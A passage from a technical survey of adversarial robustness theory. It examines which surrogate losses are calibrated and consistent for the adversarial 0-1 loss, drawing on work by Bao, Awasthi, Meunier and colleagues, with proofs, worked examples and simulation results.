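If φ is convex, so is S. S is also even, meaning that S(−α) = S(α), so S(0) is at most the average of S(α) and S(−α), which is S(α). Hence 0 minimizes S. This score lies inside the band and is attainable because some unit vector w is perpendicular to x. The lowest risk inside the band therefore equals the lowest risk overall, and calibration fails. Bao and colleagues assume nothing else about φ, so the theorem also covers the squared loss, which is not monotone.

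Convex losses fail in different ways. The logistic sum is 1.386 at α = 0 and rises to 1.627 at α = 1, so minimizing it moves the score to the middle of the band. The hinge sum is 2 for every α between −1 and 1, so safe and vulnerable scores both minimize it.

The logistic loss can also fail when η is not 1/2. In the earlier example with η = 0.6, the best logistic score was about 0.405. If ε = 0.5, that score is inside the band, where the adversarial conditional risk is 1. A score above 0.5 would reduce the risk to 0.4.

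### The condition for bounded losses

A calibrated loss must make S larger inside the band than outside it. Bao and colleagues look for such losses among those that are bounded, continuous and non-increasing, with φ(−α) > φ(α) for α in (ε, 1]. They also assume that the conditional risk C_φ(η, α) is quasiconcave in α for every η. A quasiconcave function never dips between two higher values, so its minimum over any closed interval is at an endpoint. Under these assumptions, φ is calibrated for the adversarial 0-1 loss if and only if

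φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α in (ε, 1].

The proof starts with η = 1/2. Because S is even and quasiconcave, it never increases as α moves away from 0. Its minimum is therefore S(ε) in the band and S(‖x‖) over all attainable scores. Calibration at this η requires S(ε) > S(‖x‖), and ‖x‖ can be any number in (ε, 1].

Let r = ‖x‖ and suppose η > 1/2. Since φ is non-increasing, the difference C_φ(η, ε) − C_φ(η, r) does not decrease as η grows, so it is at least its value at η = 1/2, which is (S(ε) − S(r))/2 and positive. A score α between 0 and ε has a risk at least as high as that of ε. The risk of a negative score −a exceeds that of a by (2η − 1)(φ(−a) − φ(a)), which is never negative and is strictly positive when a > ε. Every score of at most ε therefore has a higher conditional risk than the score r.

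These are the sums for several losses when ε = 0.5:

| Loss | S(0) | S(0.5) | S(0.75) | S(1) | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | no |
| Logistic | 1.386 | 1.448 | 1.524 | 1.627 | no |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Ramp shifted by 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | no |
| Ramp shifted by 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.55 | 1.425 | 1.3 | yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by 0.5 | 1.245 | 1.231 | 1.215 | 1.195 | yes |
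| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.8 | 2 | 1.375 | 1.063 | 1 | yes |

A shift by β replaces φ(t) with φ(t − β). The ramp loss shifted by 0.6 is (1.6 − t)/2, capped at 1. At a score of 0.5, the loss is 0.55 for the label +1 and 1 for the label −1 (1.05 without the cap), so the sum is 1.55. At a score of 1, the sum is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. The sum falls because a more extreme score keeps reducing the loss on one label, while the cap stops the loss on the other from growing.

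Without a shift, the ramp and sigmoid losses are symmetric, which means that φ(α) + φ(−α) is constant. Symmetric losses are useful against random label noise, but because the sum is constant, they cannot penalize predictions in the band around the decision boundary. A non-convex loss is therefore not necessarily calibrated.

### Which shifts work

The shifted ramp is calibrated when 1 − ε ≤ β ≤ 1 + ε. Bao and colleagues state this range without its endpoints, but their condition holds there too. With a shift below 1 − ε, the sum remains flat beyond the band, as it does up to α = 0.8 when β = 0.2. With a shift above 1 + ε, φ(α) and φ(−α) both equal 1 over a range wider than the band, so some safe scores again have the same loss as vulnerable ones.

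The sigmoid is calibrated for every β > 0, because its sum then strictly decreases as α moves away from 0. Later work on all measurable functions generalizes this construction and calls the resulting losses shifted odd losses. The advantage of a safe score can still be tiny. With β = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, S(0.5) exceeds S(1) by only about 0.0008.

These ranges also determine whether adversarial training with each loss is calibrated, since taking the supremum over the ball shifts the loss by β = ε. Adversarial training is calibrated with the sigmoid loss for every radius ε, but with the ramp loss only if ε ≥ 1/2, which is a very large perturbation when all inputs lie in the unit ball.

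Bao and colleagues also construct a loss that is calibrated without a shift. Their modified squared loss is 1 for t ≤ 0, (1 − t)² for t between 0 and 1, and 0 for t > 1. It is calibrated for shifts from 0 to ε. When ε ≤ 2/5, it is also calibrated for some small negative shifts, although the conditional risk need not be quasiconcave for them.

For the ρ-margin loss, the sum is S(α) = 1 + max{0, 1 − |α|/ρ}. It is higher at ε than at every larger score exactly when ρ > ε. When ρ ≤ ε, the sum has already fallen to 1 at ε.

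### What the corrected definition changed

The 2020 definition compared the risk of a score with the lowest risk attainable at any input, instead of the lowest attainable at the same input. For the losses in the theorem, S is lowest at inputs of norm 1, so the 2020 condition was only S(ε) > S(1). The ramp shifted by 0.2 satisfies this when ε = 0.5, because 1.2 > 1.1. But at an input of norm 0.75, every attainable score gives the same sum, 1.2, so minimizing the surrogate there does not move the score out of the band. The original paper had accepted all ramp shifts between 0 and 2. The wording of the theorem on convex losses stayed the same, but its proof changed.

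Even under the right definition, the guarantee weakens near the edge of the region where robustness is possible. At η = 1/2, with the ramp shifted by 0.6 and ε = 0.5, the best score inside the band has a surrogate excess of (‖x‖ − ε)/4. This excess is 0.125 when ‖x‖ = 1 and 0.025 when ‖x‖ = 0.6, but the excess adversarial risk is 1/2 at both inputs.

The same happens with any continuous margin loss. As ‖x‖ approaches ε from above, the scores outside the band come arbitrarily close to those inside it, and so do their surrogate risks. Calibration for unit-norm linear models is therefore never uniform over all inputs. Bao and colleagues note that an excess-risk bound valid for every distribution needs uniform calibration, so their positive theorem does not give such a bound.

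### Generalized linear models and networks

Awasthi and colleagues extended the analysis in April 2021 to two larger classes. A generalized linear model has the form

f(x) = g(w · x) + b, with ‖w‖ = 1 and |b| ≤ G,

where g is continuous and non-decreasing. With g(z) = max{0, z}, this is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU) plus a constant. The one-layer ReLU networks are the sums

f(x) = Σ u_j max{0, w_j · x}, with Σ|u_j| ≤ Λ and ‖w_j‖ ≤ W.

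A month later, *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) strengthened these results. The April paper had studied calibration that is uniform over all inputs as well as all η. The May paper studied ordinary calibration, a weaker property that is still enough for the usual step from calibration to consistency, when that step is valid. Proving that a loss lacks this weaker property is harder and more informative.

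Convex margin losses are not calibrated, for much the same reason as before. Suppose that at some input x₀ the class contains a function that is positive on the whole ball around x₀, one that is negative on the whole ball, and one that equals 0 at x₀. At η = 1/2 no score has a conditional risk below φ(0). A score of 0 attains this value, but the adversary can force an error for either label. Linear models, one-layer ReLU networks and the class of all measurable functions meet these assumptions for ε < 1. The single ReLU with a constant meets them when G > ε.

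The supremum-based surrogate needs a separate proof, because it is no longer a simple shift. For a convex, non-increasing φ, with m and M again the lowest and highest scores in the ball around x₀, the conditional risk at η = 1/2 satisfies

½φ(m) + ½φ(−M) ≥ φ((m − M)/2) ≥ φ(0).

The first inequality follows from convexity, and the second holds because m ≤ M and φ is non-increasing. The zero function attains φ(0), so the surrogate is not calibrated for any class that contains it and meets the assumption about the ball. The argument does not depend on counting a score of 0 as an error. In a network class, one can replace the zero function with functions that take tiny values of both signs in the ball, and their surrogate risk also approaches φ(0).

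The theorem covers adversarial training with a convex loss, the combination practitioners use most. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the poor choice of surrogate may help explain why networks are much less accurate under attack than on clean data. The theorem does not establish this. Calibration has to hold for every η, so the proof needs only one value at which it fails, and it uses an input whose two labels are equally likely. Such inputs may be rare in image datasets.

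### The ρ-margin loss in larger classes

For the single ReLU with G > 1 + ε, the ρ-margin loss without a supremum is calibrated exactly when ε < ρ ≤ G. The lower limit arises because, as in the linear case, the function changes by at most ε over a distance of ε, so a perturbation of that size cannot change the sign of a score beyond ±ε. The upper limit arises because a ReLU is never negative, so scores can go down only to −G but can go up to G + ‖x‖. If ρ were larger than G, the loss would still be falling at G, and positive scores could reach lower values of the loss than negative ones. For η slightly below 1/2, a positive score would then have the lowest surrogate risk even though −1 is the more likely label.

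The April paper proved the calibration result only for unbounded G. Awasthi and colleagues removed that restriction in May. They also restated the condition S(ε) > S(α) for linear models with a weaker assumption, requiring quasiconcavity only at η = 1/2. Their proof cites a lemma from the 2020 paper that the corrigendum shows to be false, by means of a loss whose conditional risk is quasiconcave at η = 1/2 but not at η = 0.6. The theorem survives, because the argument given above uses only that φ and S do not increase as the score grows from 0. (For the ρ-margin loss, the May paper prints the requirement for linear models as ρ > 1, but its own condition gives ρ > ε.)

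For networks, both papers study the supremum-based ρ-margin loss. The April proof that this loss is calibrated requires an unbounded Λ. The May theorem shows that it is calibrated for every ρ > 0 and every symmetric hypothesis class, meaning one that contains −f whenever it contains f. Symmetric classes include linear models, one-layer ReLU networks with any Λ and W, and all measurable functions.

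A direct calculation shows why. Fix an input, take η ≥ 1/2, and let a be the largest value that any function in the class can guarantee throughout the ball. If a is not positive, the adversary always wins and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise put q = min{1, a/ρ}. The surrogate is exactly 1 whenever the adversary can cause an error, so the lowest conditional surrogate risk is 1 − ηq. Any function in the class falls into one of three cases:

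| Behaviour of f in the ball | Excess adversarial risk | Excess surrogate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Positive throughout | 0 | at least 0 |
| Takes both signs, or the value 0 | η | ηq |
| Negative throughout | 2η − 1 | at least (2η − 1)q |

In every row the surrogate excess is at least q times the adversarial excess, where q > 0. A convex loss cannot reproduce the middle row because it exceeds φ(0) for scores on the wrong side of zero, and at η = 1/2 this increase cancels any reduction in loss that a firm prediction achieves on the other label.

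The factor q also explains the difference between the two papers. For linear models a = ‖x‖ − ε, and for the networks a = ΛW(‖x‖ − ε). With ΛW = 4, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.5, q is 0.4 at an input of norm 0.6 and tends to 0 as the norm approaches 0.5. Calibration therefore holds at each input but not uniformly. If Λ is unbounded, q equals 1 at every input with norm above ε, and calibration is uniform.

A surrogate can also be calibrated trivially. The May paper proves that every surrogate is calibrated for a symmetric class if no function in the class has one sign throughout any ball, because every function then has an adversarial conditional risk of 1. This is the case for linear models on the unit ball when ε ≥ 1.

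### Convex losses when the labels are not too noisy

All the proofs against convex losses rely on η = 1/2. The Massart condition excludes that case, and Bao and colleagues added a positive theorem for it in 2021. They write the condition as |2η − 1| ≥ ξ, so ξ is twice the constant c in the earlier statement of it. As before, the class is that of unit-norm linear models. Requiring calibration only at the values of η that the condition allows, they proved that

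- the hinge loss with any shift β ≥ 0 is calibrated for every ξ > 0
- the logistic loss is calibrated for ξ > tanh(ε/2).

When η > 1/2, the conditional risk of the hinge loss is the straight line 1 + β − (2η − 1)α over the attainable scores, which lie between −1 and 1. It is lowest at the largest attainable score, ‖x‖. The best score that is wrong or vulnerable is ε, where the conditional risk is higher by (2η − 1)(‖x‖ − ε). This difference is at least ξ(‖x‖ − ε), so it stays positive for any amount of noise short of η = 1/2. Setting β = ε gives the supremum-based hinge loss, which is therefore calibrated under the same condition.

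The logistic loss is minimized at a score of log(η/(1 − η)), or at ‖x‖ if that is smaller. Calibration requires this score to exceed ε, which happens when 2η − 1 > tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.5, the likelier label must have a probability above about 0.622, so the earlier example with η = 0.6 falls just short. No lower threshold would work, because with a smaller ξ the condition allows inputs whose minimizing score is inside the band.

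The same calculation gives thresholds for other convex losses. In each case ξ must exceed the value shown:

| Loss | Threshold for ξ | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, plain or supremum-based | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic, supremum-based | tanh ε/(2 + tanh ε) | 0.047 | 0.188 |
| Logistic | tanh(ε/2) | 0.050 | 0.245 |
| Exponential, plain or supremum-based | tanh ε | 0.100 | 0.462 |
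| Squared | ε | 0.100 | 0.500 |

Taking the supremum helps the logistic loss slightly, moving the best score at η = 0.6 from 0.405 to just above 0.5. It doesn't change the minimizer of the exponential loss, because a shift only multiplies e^(−t) by a constant.

These thresholds assume ‖w‖ = 1. With ‖w‖ = B, every score is B times as large and the band extends to Bε, so the logistic threshold becomes tanh(Bε/2). At B = 10 and ε = 0.5 this is 0.987, which allows almost no label noise. The plain hinge loss is not calibrated once Bε ≥ 1, even with noiseless labels, because it reaches zero at a score of 1, which is still within the band. The supremum-based hinge loss reaches zero only at 1 + Bε and remains calibrated for every ξ > 0.

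## 2021: Calibrated losses that are not consistent

In their 2020 paper, Bao and colleagues concluded that the calibrated losses they proposed were also consistent for unit-norm linear models. Awasthi and colleagues proved this false in April 2021, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in their corrigendum in May.

### Two separate mistakes

The corrigendum fixed both the definition of calibration and the false claim that calibration implies consistency, but the two errors are independent. Correcting the definition changed only which losses count as calibrated. The claim is false under either definition, because the sigmoid loss with a positive shift is calibrated under both but not consistent.

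The same misunderstanding affected the simulations in the 2020 paper, where Bao and colleagues computed the lowest possible risks by assuming that the classifier with the lowest overall risk also has the lowest conditional risk at every input. Awasthi and colleagues attribute the disagreement between those simulations and their own to this error.

In the corrigendum, Bao and colleagues delete the claim, credit Awasthi and colleagues with the counterexample, and call a full characterization of consistency an open problem. In its review of related work, they still mistakenly write that no continuous margin loss is calibrated. The result they cite is about consistency, and their own theorem identifies continuous losses that are calibrated.

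Awasthi and colleagues later wrote that the corrigendum had not fully addressed some of their other objections. One objection concerned function classes larger than the linear models, for which the 2020 paper had analysed the loss that is 1 when y f(x) ≤ ε. This loss equals the adversarial 0-1 loss only for unit-norm linear models. The paper's results imply consistency for the shifted loss over all measurable functions, but this gives little information about an adversary who moves the inputs.

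### The missing condition

The step from calibration to consistency needs Steinwart's minimizability condition, under which a single function is close to optimal at almost every input. Its full name is P-minimizability, where P is the distribution of the data. A loss satisfies it for a class H if

inf R(f) over f in H = E[C*_H(X)],

where C*_H(x) is the lowest conditional risk that any function in H attains at x. The left side is never smaller than the right, because no function does better at an input than the best function for that input.

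Suppose a calibrated surrogate satisfies the condition, and its risk approaches the minimum over H along a sequence of functions in H. Then the surrogate excess, averaged over inputs, tends to 0, and the rest of the proof for ordinary classification applies unchanged. If the condition fails, the risk can approach the minimum over H while a fixed amount of average excess remains, and calibration does not control which inputs have that excess.

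Linear models easily fail the condition. If the weight vector w has unit norm, the model's score at an input of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between w and that input. Turning w toward one input raises the score at that input and usually lowers it at another.

For example, let ε = 0.5 and take two inputs of length 1 in the plane, 100° apart, both always labelled +1. Put 80% of the data at the first and 20% at the second. A model is robust at an input when the angle between them is less than 60°, since cos 60° = 0.5. Any w between 40° and 60° from the first input, on the side of the second, is therefore robust at both, and the lowest adversarial risk is 0. Every surrogate in this table is calibrated at this radius:

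| Loss | Average of the best conditional risks | Lowest risk in H | Angle of the best w from the first input | Adversarial risk of the best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial 0-1 loss | 0 | 0 | 40° to 60° | 0 |
| Ramp shifted by 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.405 | 14° | 0.2 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.8 | 0 | 0.087 | 37° | 0.2 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 47° to 53° | 0 |
| Supremum-based ρ-margin, ρ = 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0° | 0.2 |

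The shifted ramp loss is linear over the relevant scores, so minimizing its risk means maximizing the average score. The minimizing w points along the weighted mean of the two inputs, which is close to the first input. The score at the second input is only 0.08, so the adversary can flip its sign. A model at 50° is robust at both inputs but has a higher surrogate risk, 0.479.

Of the surrogates in the table, only the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.6 satisfies the condition, and only its minimizers are robust. With ρ = 0.8, the loss at the first input keeps falling as the score there rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and raising that score leaves the second input with a score of 0.45.

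### No continuous margin loss is consistent

A different choice of ρ made the ρ-margin loss consistent in that example. But Awasthi and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data distribution, no continuous margin loss is consistent with respect to the adversarial 0-1 loss for unit-norm linear models.

Their proof constructs a distribution on the unit disk. A fixed linear model w* labels each input x, and independent random flips then reverse some of the labels. They choose an asymmetric flip probability so that w* still has the lowest adversarial risk of any linear model, but the continuous surrogate has its minimum at a model far from w*.

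Such a distribution can exist because flipping the labels of inputs within ε of the boundary of w* leaves its adversarial risk unchanged but generally changes its surrogate risk. The adversary can make w* misclassify these inputs whatever their labels, whereas most surrogate losses assign different values to small positive and small negative margins. If the flips are more common on one side, turning w to fit them lowers the surrogate risk.

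The result does not depend on label noise. Suppose two inputs of length 1 both have label +1, and the angle between them increases toward 2 arccos ε, which is 120° for ε = 0.5. Below that angle, some w is robust at both inputs, so the minimizers of a consistent loss φ must be among such w. As the angle approaches its limit, these w give both inputs scores barely above ε. In the limit, φ(ε) must therefore be no greater than the average loss of any other w, however the data are divided between the inputs. If almost all the data are at the first input, that average is close to the loss there, so φ(ε) ≤ φ(s) for every score s from −1 to 1.

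Consider a distribution with a single input of length 1 and label +1. Since φ is continuous, scores just below ε have nearly minimal loss. The adversary can cause an error at all of these scores, although a score of 1 would be safe, so φ is not consistent.

Continuity is a necessary assumption. The 0-1 loss shifted by ε is a discontinuous margin loss that equals the target loss for this class, so it is trivially consistent but not useful as a surrogate.

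The theorem extends to adversarial training of linear models with any continuous, non-increasing loss, because taking the supremum only shifts the loss by ε. The supremum-based ρ-margin loss is therefore inconsistent for these models too, even though it is calibrated for every ρ > 0.

### Distributions on which calibration is enough

Earlier work on ordinary classification had proved consistency for restricted classes when some function in the class makes no errors. Awasthi and colleagues adapted this assumption, called realizability. Their first positive theorem states that an H-calibrated margin loss φ is consistent on every distribution that meets two conditions:

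- the lowest adversarial risk in H is 0
- some function in H attains the lowest φ-risk of any measurable function.

The second condition makes the surrogate minimizable. If one function in H matches the best measurable function on average, it must also have the best conditional risk at almost every input. The theorem allows this function to miss the minimum by a fixed tolerance, but the guarantee then does not cover surrogate excess risks at or below that tolerance, so it generally does not ensure an arbitrarily small adversarial excess risk.

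For linear models, Awasthi and colleagues relax the first condition in the version published at NeurIPS, requiring only that some linear model attain the lowest adversarial risk of any measurable function. This allows noisy labels. When the tolerance is zero, the second condition is sufficient by itself, because it makes the surrogate minimizable and the argument above for minimizable surrogates does not depend on the size of the adversarial risk.

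The second condition is more restrictive for some losses than for others. For the ρ-margin loss and noiseless labels, it requires a function in H whose margin is at least ρ at almost every example. In the two-input example, a linear model can reach a margin of 0.64 at both inputs, so the condition holds for ρ = 0.6 but not for ρ = 0.8.

Bao and colleagues observe in the corrigendum that the theorem also covers convex losses. Zero adversarial risk implies noiseless labels, and without label noise the hinge and logistic losses are calibrated for linear models. The observation is correct, but the theorem almost never applies to these two losses. With inputs in the unit ball, the hinge risk of a unit-norm model is 0 only if every positive example is at w and every negative example is at −w. The logistic risk is never 0. The rescaled hinge loss max{0, 1 − t/ρ} with ρ > ε is more useful because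 it reaches zero at a smaller margin. On noiseless data, it meets the theorem's condition exactly when the ρ-margin loss does.

A second positive theorem, for supremum-based losses, keeps the same two conditions, with the second still stated for the plain loss φ, and assumes that the supremum-based version of φ is calibrated. Awasthi and colleagues conclude from it that the supremum-based ρ-margin loss is consistent on all such distributions for every symmetric class H.

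The last row of the table shows that this conclusion is too broad. The example meets every condition, since the linear models are symmetric, the lowest adversarial risk is 0, and a model at 50° has a plain ρ-margin risk of 0 when ρ = 0.6. But the supremum-based loss first subtracts 0.5 from each score. A model that points directly at the first input then has a risk of 0.333, while any model robust at both inputs has a risk of at least 0.645. The minimizer misclassifies the second input. The theorem would need its second condition to hold for the supremum-based loss, which here means a margin of ρ throughout the ball around each example.

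The problem disappears if functions in H can be scaled up freely. Multiplying a robust network by a large constant raises its margins in each ball above ρ, so its surrogate risk approaches its adversarial risk. The April paper's corollary for networks is unaffected because it assumed an unbounded Λ, which permits this scaling. The class of all measurable functions also permits it.

### The Unit Circle simulation

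Awasthi and colleagues also tested the claim numerically on two distributions in the plane. They estimated every risk from 10 million samples and searched a grid of directions for the best linear model. Sampling error in the training data therefore has almost no effect on the results.

In the first simulation, which Awasthi and colleagues call Unit Circle, the inputs are drawn uniformly from the circle of radius 1, and ε is √2/2, about 0.707. The label is +1 on the right half of the circle and −1 on the lower left quarter. On the upper left quarter it is −1 with probability 3/4.

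At this radius, a linear model is robust on at most two opposite quarter-circles. The other half of the inputs are always vulnerable, so its adversarial risk is at least 0.5. The model at 45° (0.785 radians) reaches this minimum because, as in the idea behind the theorem, all the labels that disagree with it are outside its two safe arcs, the upper right and lower left quarters.

| Loss | Best angle, Unit Circle | Adversarial risk, Unit Circle | Adversarial risk, Segments |
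|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.785 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0.142 | 0.526 | 0.078 |
| Logistic | 0.141 | 0.526 | 0.076 |
| Ramp | 0.129 | 0.526 | 0.078 |
| Sigmoid | 0.132 | 0.526 | 0.078 |
| max{0, ε/2 − t} | not tested | not tested | 0.011 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.109 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

All four surrogates, which Awasthi and colleagues shifted slightly to the right, choose nearly the same wrong model. To see why, write the conditional risk of a score α as

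½[φ(α) + φ(−α)] + (η − ½)[φ(α) − φ(−α)].

The first bracket is the sum S(α) that determines whether these losses are calibrated. On a uniform circle, its average is the same for every w, because rotating the model does not change the distribution of its scores. The first bracket therefore has no effect on which w minimizes the surrogate risk, which depends only on the second bracket. For the hinge loss, the second bracket is a straight line, so the best w points along the mean of YX, at an angle of arctan(1/7), or 0.142 radians. The calculated adversarial risk at this angle is 0.5256, which agrees with the simulation.

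The April paper gives the ramp loss a shift of 0.2. The published version gives a shift of 0.92 but reports the same results for this loss. Those results match a shift of 0.2. For Segments, the reported surrogate risk is 0.345, whereas a shift of 0.92 would make it about 0.706. Under the corrected definition, the ramp loss with a shift of 0.92 is calibrated at the radius used in each simulation, but with a shift of 0.2 it is calibrated at neither.

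The refutation does not depend on this. With a shift of 0.92, the best model on the Unit Circle would be at about 0.077 radians, with a slightly worse adversarial risk of 0.528, and the sigmoid loss is calibrated for any positive shift. One such failure disproves a claim about all distributions, but it does not show how often calibrated losses fail on real data.

### The Segments simulation

The second simulation, with ε = 0.1, tests whether zero adversarial risk in H is sufficient without the condition on the surrogate. The positive examples lie on a vertical segment 0.109 to the right of the origin, from the horizontal axis up to the unit circle. The negative examples lie on the reflection of this segment through the origin. The vertical line through the origin separates the classes with a margin of 0.109, which is larger than ε, so its adversarial risk is 0.

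The four common losses have no reason to stop at a margin of 0.109. Tilting the boundary gives most examples much larger margins and leaves a few near the ends of the segments vulnerable. In the published results, this produces adversarial risks between 0.076 and 0.078. (The April paper prints 0.0701 for the hinge loss, but the hinge and ramp losses select the same model there, and Awasthi and colleagues later printed 0.0781 for both.)

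Minimizing the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.109 gives an adversarial risk of 0. The surrogate risk is 0 only for the vertical boundary, since any tilt reduces some margin below 0.109. In another experiment, with finite samples, the adversarial risk fell toward 0 as the sample grew for this loss but not for the ramp loss.

This success depends on knowing the gap between the classes. With ρ = 0.2 the loss is still calibrated, but its best linear model has an adversarial risk of about 0.026. The comparison also doesn't show that non-convex losses are better in general, since the convex loss max{0, 1 − t/0.109} would have the same unique minimizer as the ρ-margin loss. The convex loss max{0, ε/2 − t} fails because it reaches zero at a margin of 0.05, which is smaller than the perturbation. Awasthi and colleagues report a boundary tilted by 30°, but every boundary tilted in that direction by up to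 about 63° also has zero surrogate risk.

### The corrigendum's simulations

In May 2021, Bao and colleagues replaced their original simulations with new ones that follow the course of training rather than computing the best model directly. They trained linear classifiers on 500 points from each of two synthetic datasets in the plane, using 3,000 steps of gradient descent, and measured both excess risks on 500 test points.

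The twonorm dataset has two Gaussian classes centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The advnorm dataset has the same centres and a standard deviation of 0.142, but every positive example whose coordinates sum to between 0 and 0.25 is relabelled −1. On both datasets, the adversarial excess risk tended to 0 for the ramp and sigmoid losses but not for the logistic loss. The hinge loss came close to the optimum on twonorm but not on advnorm.

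Bao and colleagues take this to indicate that calibrated losses can be consistent on distributions outside the realizability theorem. This is compatible with the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, under which every continuous loss is inconsistent on some distribution, but not necessarily on all.

Twonorm, however, cannot distinguish calibrated losses from uncalibrated ones. For a unit-norm model without an intercept, the margin is Gaussian with the same variance for every w. Every strictly decreasing loss, including the logistic loss, therefore has its lowest risk at the w with the largest mean margin, which is the robust optimum. Bao and colleagues also fitted an intercept, but by symmetry the best intercept for a convex loss is 0. The logistic loss is thus consistent on this distribution, so its poor result must come from the finite samples, the optimization or the numerical estimates of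 the minimum risks.

The hinge loss's failure on advnorm has another explanation, which must be the intercept. The data are symmetric about the diagonal, so without an intercept the best hinge model points along the diagonal, as the robust optimum does. In the corrigendum's illustration of this dataset, 10.4% of the inputs lie within 0.1 of the hinge boundary, compared with 1.2% for the ramp boundary. This is evidence that the hinge loss can place the boundary badly, but for a larger class of models than the calibration theorems cover.

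Bao and colleagues also compared the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5. These are the average adversarial error rates over 50 trials:

| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.321 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.281 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.107 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.307 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 0.269 |
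| 0 and 5 | 0.233 | 0.340 | 0.233 | 0.269 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.287 |
| 0 and 7 | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.302 |
| 0 and 8 | 0.096 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.263 |
| 0 and 9 | 0.082 | 0.101 | 0.092 | 0.279 |

Bao and colleagues summarize the results as showing that non-convex losses, especially the ramp loss, outperform convex ones. The non-convex losses do outperform the logistic loss in every case except the sigmoid loss on 0 and 5. The ramp loss has a lower error than the hinge loss on six of the nine pairs, ties on one and is slightly worse on two, but most of the differences are about 0.01 or less. The sigmoid loss does worse than the hinge loss on seven pairs.

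Calibration doesn't explain this ranking. At ε = 0.1 the ramp loss is calibrated only for shifts between 0.9 and 1.1, so the version with a shift of 0.5, which has the best results overall, is not calibrated. The sigmoid loss is calibrated but usually does worse than the hinge loss, which is not calibrated. The lowest adversarial risk a linear model could reach on these digits is also unknown, so the error rates show how well each loss worked in practice but not whether any of them is consistent.

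## 2022: Allowing every measurable function

The theorem that rules out every continuous margin loss applies only to unit-norm linear models. Other measurable functions can have much larger scores, and they can change their score at one input without affecting the others. In the earlier example of two inputs 100° apart, both always labelled +1, the constant function 10 is robust at both inputs and has a supremum-based ρ-margin loss of 0, while the best linear model for that loss was robust at only one. Among all measurable functions, only the adversary's perturbations link the scores at different inputs, so the question of whether some continuous loss is consistent was open again.

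Laurent Meunier and colleagues studied this version of the problem in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (NeurIPS 2022). They thought it was premature to study restricted classes of functions with an adversary, because the link between calibration and consistency is unclear for such classes even without one.

Meunier and colleagues also objected to counting a score of 0 as an error for both labels, as the papers on linear models had done. Suppose all the data are at one input, the two labels are equally likely, and there is no adversary. A score of 0 then minimizes every convex margin loss. Under that convention its error is 1, while the minimum is 1/2, so every convex loss would be inconsistent even in ordinary classification. They therefore let a score of 0 predict one fixed label. Convex losses still fail under this convention, but the proof has to use functions that change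 sign.

### Calibration over all measurable functions

A loss φ is adversarially calibrated at level ε if its supremum-based surrogate is calibrated for the adversarial 0-1 loss over all measurable functions. For a non-increasing φ, the conditional risk of that surrogate is again ηφ(m) + (1 − η)φ(−M), where m and M are the lowest and highest values of f in the ball around x.

An adversary has no effect on a function that is constant on the ball, so the lowest conditional surrogate risk is C*_φ(η), the same as in ordinary classification. The supremum-based surrogate is therefore minimizable only when the adversary leaves the distribution's minimum surrogate risk unchanged. The adversary does change this risk for the two noiseless points at 0 and 1.5.

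Meunier and colleagues found that a continuous margin loss can be adversarially calibrated only if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and a score of 0 does not minimize

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α).

In the notation used so far, the second requirement is C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0). It is necessary for the same reason that ruled out convex losses. At η = 1/2, functions that take tiny values of both signs in the ball have a conditional surrogate risk close to φ(0), but their adversarial conditional risk is 1 instead of 1/2.

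Their Theorem 3.2 gives the converse. If φ is also decreasing, and strictly decreasing near 0, the two requirements are sufficient, and calibration is uniform over all x and η.

A short argument shows why. Suppose f takes both signs in the ball. Then m ≤ 0 ≤ M, so φ(m) and φ(−M) are both at least φ(0), and so is the conditional risk, whatever the value of η. The minimum C*_φ(η) is concave in η and symmetric around 1/2, so it never exceeds C*_φ(1/2). A function that changes sign in the ball therefore has a surrogate excess of at least

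φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2),

which is positive and does not depend on x, η or ε. Any function with a smaller excess has one sign on the whole ball. The adversary cannot change its prediction, and ordinary calibration ensures that a small enough surrogate excess makes the remaining error small.

The printed proof instead uses the limits of the scores at two points in the ball. For η other than 1/2, it assumes that an error excess below 1/2 must be zero, which is false when η is close to 1/2. The theorem is still correct, because the argument above covers those values too. That argument also works without strict decrease near 0.

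The radius ε does not appear in the condition, so a non-increasing loss is calibrated at every radius or at none. For unit-norm linear models the radius mattered, and adversarial training with the plain sigmoid loss was calibrated for every ε > 0, because the score of such a model varies by 2ε across each ball and cannot be almost constant there. A measurable function can stay within 1/n of zero on the whole ball and still change sign. When the labels are equally likely, the sigmoid loss gives such a function a conditional risk close to the minimum of 1/2.

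The condition excludes all convex losses. It also excludes symmetric losses such as the unshifted sigmoid and ramp, which have the form λ + ψ(α), where ψ is an odd function.

### Shifted odd losses

Moving such a loss to the right makes it calibrated. Meunier and colleagues define a shifted odd loss as

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ), with λ ≥ 0 and τ > 0,

where ψ is continuous, odd and decreasing, never falls below −λ, and decreases strictly near 0. Because ψ is odd, the conditional risk at η = 1/2 is

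λ + ½[ψ(α − τ) − ψ(α + τ)].

At α = 0 this equals λ − ψ(τ), which is greater than λ. As α grows, the two values of ψ approach the same limit and the risk tends to λ, so a score of 0 is not a minimizer.

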